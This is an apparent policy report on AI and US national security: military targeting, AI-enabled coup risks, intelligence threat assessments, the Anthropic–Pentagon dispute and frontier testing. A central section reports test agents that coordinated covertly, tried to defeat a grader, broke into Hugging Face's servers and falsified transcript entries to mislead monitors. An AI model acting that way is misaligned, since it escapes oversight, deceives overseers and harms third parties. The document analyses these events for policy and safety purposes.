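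Outsiders also struggle to find out what the military has done with AI. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, and The Independent looked into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson now says there is "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes did. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the Minab report until after the elections, even though officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill both contained language meant to force the report's release.

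A much larger danger is that a small group could use AI to take over a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. According to a summary of the report, even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. A president who tells troops to arrest the legislature needs thousands of them to obey, and some may refuse.

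Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check in several ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took orders from him. A few people might also have sole access to systems far better than any human at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. The report is about systems that surpass top human experts in such fields, and nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives.

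NSPM-11's standards offer little protection here. They call for steerable and controllable systems, which is sensible when the people in charge obey the law, but a plotter would want the same qualities. The memorandum's preference for several vendors helps more, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company's products. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent suppliers.

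Supporters of the agencies can fairly reply that keeping AI away from the state would leave it with private companies, whose leaders Davidson and colleagues count among the people most likely to plot a coup. Nobody elects chief executives, and only a government can compel them to open their companies' systems to inspection. Spreading capabilities widely would not remove the danger either. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a forum post, argues that as powerful hacking tools spread, a smaller group could disrupt a state at a critical moment. The openness that Kapoor and Narayanan favour might therefore make it harder for a president to seize power but easier for a small group of conspirators.

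### Independent testing and divided power

Leicht shares many of these fears but does not think anyone can stop securitisation. He argues that the risks are real and that politicians who see them will insist on control. He would divide that control, with a continuing role for civilian agencies, protection for whistleblowers, legislation from Congress, and outside evaluators skilled enough that the NSA could not claim to be the only competent judge. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what had gone wrong.

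Support for independent testing is the closest these critics come to agreeing with people who want the government to prepare for catastrophe. Khlaaf and West want scrutiny by people with no stake in selling AI. Kapoor and Narayanan support audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties. But they would test for different things, and a model could pass any one of their tests and fail the others. Given the same military model, Khlaaf would measure how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, Davidson would look for hidden instructions, and an official worried about epidemics would ask it about viruses.

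Trump's decisions since August have been mixed by these critics' standards. He put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, although Leicht had warned against letting control of AI policy pass to the intelligence agencies. But the companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire external auditors. They could still replace an auditor who finds too many problems, so this falls well short of the independence that Khlaaf and West have in mind.

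## Is loss of control a security threat, or only misuse?

Khlaaf's objection to talk of AI agents "going rogue" bears on a wider dispute about what security agencies should look for. If a person is always behind serious harm from AI, the agencies can keep doing what they do best, finding and stopping hostile people. If AI systems can also cause such harm without anyone intending it, the agencies need to watch American companies' own test laboratories.

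### What the agencies say in public

US intelligence agencies publish a joint threat assessment every year. The 2025 edition treated AI mainly as a technology that foreign rivals, above all China, were developing. The 2026 edition, published in March, gave AI its own section (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major subtheme, but noted that the agencies had left out disinformation.

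Most of the new section is still about competition. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and say it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. They also write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering against the "risk of AI autonomy" before they are widely deployed.

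Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used stronger words when she presented the assessment to senators on 18 March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is close to a definition of loss of control.

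Neither Gabbard's statement nor the AI section gives an estimate of how likely loss of control is. The agencies do quantify the missile threat to the United States, which they expect to grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. But on AI they say only that humans ought to keep control, which does not help an official decide how much to spend on the problem.

The document's purpose partly explains the gap. It mainly covers threats in the coming year, and its foreword describes intelligence as a source of warning about "adversary intent and capabilities". That description does not obviously include a runaway AI system that belongs to no adversary.

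Misuse fits the agencies' method much better than loss of control does, although the assessment covers it unevenly. Gabbard told the senators that AI would probably speed up cyber threats. Her example was an extortion campaign in August 2025, in which criminals used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions in several countries. The agencies also warn that new biotechnology could produce novel threats. They list synthetic biology and genomic editing among the technologies involved, but not AI.

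The nearest British statements are similarly divided. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of how attackers' use of AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. In a speech that October, Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, said his organisation was also considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight. He said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios. The heads of two major security services have therefore said that loss of control is part of their work, but neither has published an estimate of the danger.

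### How much AI helps people who mean harm

Misuse may be no better documented as a danger than loss of control. The best experiment relevant to the most feared kind of misuse, a biological attack, found that AI help had little effect. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 participants who had little or no experience of such work. One group could use AI models available in mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material.

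In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The groups were about the same size, so this is a difference of four people versus five, which is too small to show which group had better help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

This is reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but less so than it looks. So few people succeeded that the trial could not reliably have distinguished even a large effect from luck, such as AI doubling the number of successes from five to ten. The trial is also weak evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step. Developers have since released much more capable models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

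Developers have had to make decisions without such evidence. In July 2025, before the trial had a result, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are companies' judgements about their own products. They suggest worrying first about groups that already have money and expertise, rather than amateurs. Intelligence agencies are also best placed to watch those groups.

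The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because real attackers have used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic published "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. The model's output also included false reports of success, so the spies had to check its results.

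Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who abuse them. If its account is right, the campaign was plainly misuse. Human operators picked the targets, deceived the model about the purpose of the work and wanted what the model found. A government can respond to such operators with sanctions, indictments or an attack of its own.

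### The attack on Hugging Face

No such operator was behind the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without unrestricted internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

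The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous autonomy, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

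OpenAI told the agents to use one particular flaw for each task, but the benchmark's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of cases the flaw does not allow a successful attack. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

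Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. They could have submitted those answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this grader, but OpenAI was not using one.

That effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face to look for data that would show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solutions. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

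According to OpenAI, its agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, gained administrator-level control of one group of connected machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and worked out the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

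OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Its technical report traces the agents' habit of leaving notes to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By about 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised against stopping it. A week later, the agents' activity brought down the software service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

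### Poor containment

On one reading, OpenAI ran programs designed to break into computers in a poorly secured test environment, gave many of them impossible tasks and ignored the alarms. Each of these failures has an ordinary remedy. OpenAI could have checked the tasks, separated the agents properly and stopped the tests in June. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that the filters OpenAI normally applies to GPT-5.6 Sol would have blocked many of the actions.

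The agents also showed little sign of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been rather cautious while working out what it could do. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, whereas a system trying to escape would presumably have tried harder.

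People who hold this reading can also cite an assessment that METR made earlier in the year, with access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not keep them running against a determined effort to shut them down.

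### A small case of loss of control

The other reading focuses on what the agents did once they had a way out, because weak containment explains how they escaped but not why so many joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw. Many recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

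The agents also organised themselves in ways that OpenAI had not planned. One assigned work to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results, because the experiments would produce information for the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents together reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

Most worryingly, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain such false entries. All the entries that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader rather than people. But people read the same transcripts to find out what an agent has done, so if the agents had used the method on a large scale, they could have misled their overseers without intending to.

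OpenAI accepts much of this reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The two failures may have a common origin. The research model went through part of its training while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned then that breaking out was useful. If so, poor containment in May helped make the model harder to contain in July.

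The investigation has limits that affect both interpretations. The transcripts were so long that the three researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers found no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

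### What happened next, and what would settle the question

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause more directly to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Probing a website is much less serious than breaking into it, and sending questions to a chatbot harms nobody, but the September case matters because it came almost four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat of July.

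The agents may still be controllable, since OpenAI may not have finished its repairs. But repeated cases like this make it harder to blame one badly built test. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards.

In July the agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but they were beyond correction only in a weak sense. OpenAI did not stop the attack for more than a week because it did not know about it, and Hugging Face's measures worked once it acted. A catastrophe would require people to know what was happening, try to stop it and fail, while the harm was enormous, and nothing like that has happened.

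An experiment could show how much the two cases differ. Researchers could put the same kind of agents in a sealed copy of the July network, give them impossible tasks and leave a way out. Halfway through, a person would order them to stop. If the agents obeyed, and also behaved well when the tasks were solvable, this would support the containment reading, and better test design would remove most of the danger. If some of them carried on after the order, hid their work from the person who gave it or arranged to keep running after a shutdown, the fault would lie in the models, and stronger containment would only delay the danger.

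The evidence from July does not settle this. Some agents arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended, but only to learn about the grader. The agents that had coordinated the attack all stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know. Hugging Face had not yet shut anyone out, so nobody saw how those agents would have reacted to being cut off. The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage, which is a sensible precaution but means that outsiders cannot test how it would behave.

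In the short run, which reading is right matters less to a security agency than to a scientist. Hugging Face would have suffered the same losses from either cause, and an agency that waits for proof that a system resists shutdown might get it during a disaster. In the long run, the readings lead to different policies. If containment is the problem, the government needs inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory's test network is sound. If the models are the problem, it also needs people who can judge whether a model is safe to run at all.

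### How the security agencies responded

Since October the US government has mostly put demands on the companies. The Super Intelligence Force's warning about late notification fits the events of July, since Hugging Face had announced its breach four days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. The early-warning system that Michael is to build could help with the next case, depending on what companies must report. A rule that covered only breaches would have missed the best warning anyone had, the agents' first notes to each other in May, which only seemed odd at the time.

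Neither the Force's action over the visa applications nor the December agreement on unexpected access depends on there being an adversary, which is a change from the threat assessment's approach.

Other parts of the government still look for a culprit. The Justice Department's October list of possible offenders contains only people and organisations. Prosecutors can charge a reckless company, but they can't charge anyone with planning the attack on Hugging Face, because no person planned it. In the classified tests under EO 14409, a model could score the same whether it stayed within its instructions or organised 700 copies of itself to ignore them.

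The first annual threat assessment since the attack, due in 2027, will be the best public sign of whether the intelligence agencies have changed their minds. The agencies could repeat that humans should stay in control, or they could estimate how likely humans are to lose it, as they already do for much more ordinary dangers.

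## May a developer limit how the military uses its model?

The company that trains a model is usually the first to learn what it does badly. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a developer may set limits on military use in its contract, or whether the armed forces may use a model they have bought for any lawful purpose.

### From a contract to a blacklist

According to Anthropic's petition in the later court case, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives the start as 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*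 (2026).

According to Anthropic's petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted that September on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry, telling his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

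Anthropic kept its two limits, and the talks failed. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that buying from it endangers national security. They also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record supporting them "slim".

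### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
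| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had misused the law and had also violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

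Their September ruling depended on the wording of the second law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling, so it did not matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought this law required malicious intent as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

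The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government customers, after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The judges also noted that Claude had refused some requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. Steptoe adds that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

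The judges also accepted that no milder measure was available, and they excused the Pentagon for skipping steps the law requires before a designation. They found no retaliation because, in their view, the Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused a contract term and because of that refusal, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

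Under this reasoning, a secretary of defense could describe almost any AI supplier as a risk, because every developer's training shapes what its model will and won't do. In its petition, Anthropic similarly complains that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A court would still ask whether such a designation was reasonable, but the ruling gives suppliers good reason to avoid an argument with the Pentagon.

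On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

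In the meantime, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. They may still use it in other work, so the remaining restriction is much narrower than the original ban. The Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

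### Who should decide

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war into American law, and officers answer to both, but voters had no say in Anthropic's usage policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

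The practical worry is that a military could lose the use of a model just before an operation that depends on it. Suppose a navy plans a convoy's defence around a model that sorts radar tracks. The night before the convoy sails, the supplier's lawyers decide that the plan breaks their terms, or the model starts refusing to label vessels as hostile. The navy can't retrain its staff on another product by morning. The problem would be worse with several suppliers, each with a different list of forbidden uses.

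Anthropic's best argument for limiting military use concerns its model's competence. Makers of military equipment routinely state what it can't do, and an aircraft's load limit is not a private veto over the military. A developer has similar knowledge of its model. In the test with photographs of the Minab school, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in most trials. Results like that give a company good reason, regardless of whether a strike would be lawful, to keep its model out of weapons that fire without human approval.

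The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because a model's reliability at reading a whole city's messages is what makes it dangerous. Here Anthropic is judging what the government ought to do, so Thayer's objection has more force. The company would have to reply that existing law does not account for how cheap AI makes mass surveillance. That may be true, but changing the law is up to Congress.

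The word "lawful" also gives less protection than it seems to. Officials often interpret the law in secret, and many of the rules that restrain military AI are departmental policies that a secretary can rewrite. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, for instance, come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review of AI projects, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." A contract term would still bind the Pentagon if such a memo changed.

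The two sides disagree less about the sale itself than the lawsuits suggest. If a company states its limits before the Pentagon signs, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as it eventually did. The harder question is what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Losing a $200 million contract is an ordinary commercial risk, but a ban on all business with defence contractors could ruin a company. The threat of such a ban could also deter other companies from disclosing faults they know about.

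### The terms OpenAI reports

OpenAI kept its Pentagon work and says it also kept limits much like Anthropic's. It said in principles published on 8 July 2026 that its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company also backs legislation on the riskiest military uses and says its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

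If this description is accurate, the Pentagon blacklisted one company for insisting on limits that it accepted from another. A less damning explanation is that the wording may let officials decide what counts as directing a weapon or as mass surveillance. OpenAI would then have a promise from the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic wanted the power to refuse. The description also comes from OpenAI itself, and a company whose staff and customers dislike military work has an interest in making the limits sound firm.

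Hegseth's January instruction was meant for vendors in general, so the other companies on the Pentagon's classified networks presumably allow "any lawful use" unless they negotiated different terms, as OpenAI says it did.

### What NSPM-11 asks of suppliers

Trump set a general policy on the disputed issue on 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way. Agencies must now ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that people depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

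The clause in the White House text covers what a company can do as well as what it does. Read strictly, it rules out a remote off switch even if the supplier promises never to use it. It may also rule out a shutdown that the government approves, because the words about approval may apply only to modifications.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, so one incident is presumably not enough. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a supplier could not return by selling its model through a larger firm.

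An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year if it needs the company for national security. The agency's head must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. It is unclear from the public text whether an agency can renew a waiver. Permitted reasons include testing and the exchange of threat intelligence. This matters for catastrophic risk because a security agency could keep testing an excluded company's newest model for dangerous abilities even after it was barred from relying on that model in operations.

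### The directive on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous warfare, overlaps with a rule the Pentagon already had. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. When the Department of Defense issued the current version in January 2023, it said the directive was meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

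The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon needs their approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* extends this requirement to existing weapons that become autonomous through modification. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

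The definition is hard to apply. If an officer chooses a stretch of road and a drone picks which truck on it to hit, people can argue about who selected the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap exposed by the push for military AI, and wants the definitions updated rather than replaced. It is also unclear whether a company contract that bans "directing" autonomous weapons would cover the drone in this example.

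In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing, or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

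The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text that it has not released, so nobody outside can say what has changed. The 2023 text remains the only public guide. In September, without waiting for an update, Hegseth announced a new command focused on developing autonomous weapons, KJZZ reported.

### A dangerous fault in a deployed model

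Suppose a developer has supplied a model that helps analysts search drone video for rocket launchers. Its engineers then find that the commercial version labels some ambulances as launchers in low evening light, and they believe the military version has the same fault. If the customer were an ordinary business, they could move it to an older version the same day and send a patch two days later.

Under NSPM-11, the developer has to ask before patching the model or switching it off, because the patch is probably a material modification and switching the model off would prevent its use. The public text names no official who must answer and sets no time limit. It defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from technical malfunctions, but none of its orders uses the term. The classified annex or an individual contract may cover these points.

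The rule protects against real dangers, which give the military good reason to test a change before accepting it. A hurried patch might fix the mistake about ambulances but make the model miss launchers that then fire on troops. A hostile intelligence service that had broken into the developer's systems could send sabotage disguised as a repair. An executive who disapproved of the war could use a minor fault as a pretext for withdrawing the model.

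Delay also carries risks. If the model flags 200 vehicles a day and one in a hundred is an ambulance, analysts will be shown 20 ambulances as possible targets during a ten-day wait. Some analysts will notice the mistake, but during the war with Iran the American military was striking hundreds of targets a day, a pace that leaves little time for checking.

So far the directive on autonomous weapons does not apply, because people choose the targets. If the same model were inside a drone that attacked without further human approval, the directive would also apply. A small filter that stopped the drone from attacking vehicles with medical markings might be covered by the original approval. Retraining the model, however, could change its algorithms enough to require a new senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

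Neither regime requires a commander to keep using the faulty version or forbids the developer from reporting the fault. A good officer who got the warning on Monday would ground the drone that evening, however long the review took. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how quickly a warning reaches someone with the power to act on it.

It may not arrive quickly. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ. The developer may know even less about how a model is behaving on a classified network, and it might hesitate to report a doubtful case. The appeals court counted Anthropic's objection to a possible operation as evidence against the company, and a supplier might worry that frequent requests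 to withdraw its models would show a "pattern of conduct". Yet the same paragraph of NSPM-11 that restricts changes by suppliers also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, so a supplier that kept quiet would be undermining the policy too.

A contract could deal with much of this in advance by requiring the developer to report a dangerous fault within hours, naming an officer who must respond the same day, and suspending the affected task until that officer decides. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on the first of these steps, incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers.

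The case for letting a developer keep some means of stopping its model is strongest when the fault is a loss of control. If engineers found that the model had begun to run one command while recording another, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, each day of waiting would give it more time to act on military networks, and the officials deciding whether to stop it might be relying on false records. A second off switch, held by the developer, could help if those officials were slow or mistaken. But it would also give an intruder another way to disable the system in a war, and developers can be slow too, as OpenAI was when it took more than a week to notice its agents' attack. Trump has chosen to accept the danger of leaving the only switch with the government, although earlier in 2026 his officials needed Anthropic's cooperation to take Fable 5 off the market.

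## Should frontier testing be classified, and should it be voluntary?

Officials prefer to find a model's dangers before release, because a model that people already depend on is hard to withdraw. In the United States, they test models with the companies' consent, and increasingly in secret. Critics dispute both the voluntary basis and the secrecy, and the dispute intensified in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

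### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun similar partnerships in 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said these continued on updated terms. Meta, which signed the September accord, was not among these five companies.

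CAISI can assess a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a pumping station, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not what the model could explain without it. Testers need both versions because someone might get past the safeguard.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

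The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The new agreements added more companies. In its announcement, CAISI mentioned information sharing and "voluntary product improvements" but did not promise to publish results.

### How EO 14409 works

On 2 June Trump ordered a second testing system, with the NSA at its centre instead of CAISI. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

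1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
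5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. For example, a developer might give the NSA a model on 1 March, let a group of power companies use it from 31 March to look for flaws in their control systems, and start selling it to the public in May.

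Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order also does not give anyone a right to sue the government over how officials carry it out.

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given the government more time, up to 90 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. BGR also reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, calls the shorter period a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was much the same. The change matters more to the testers, because a team that needed six weeks to build a realistic copy of a power company's network could have done so under the draft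 but not under the order.

The test covers only cyber capability, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, which cover national security risks more generally.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Within days of EO 14409, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal on 9 June. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

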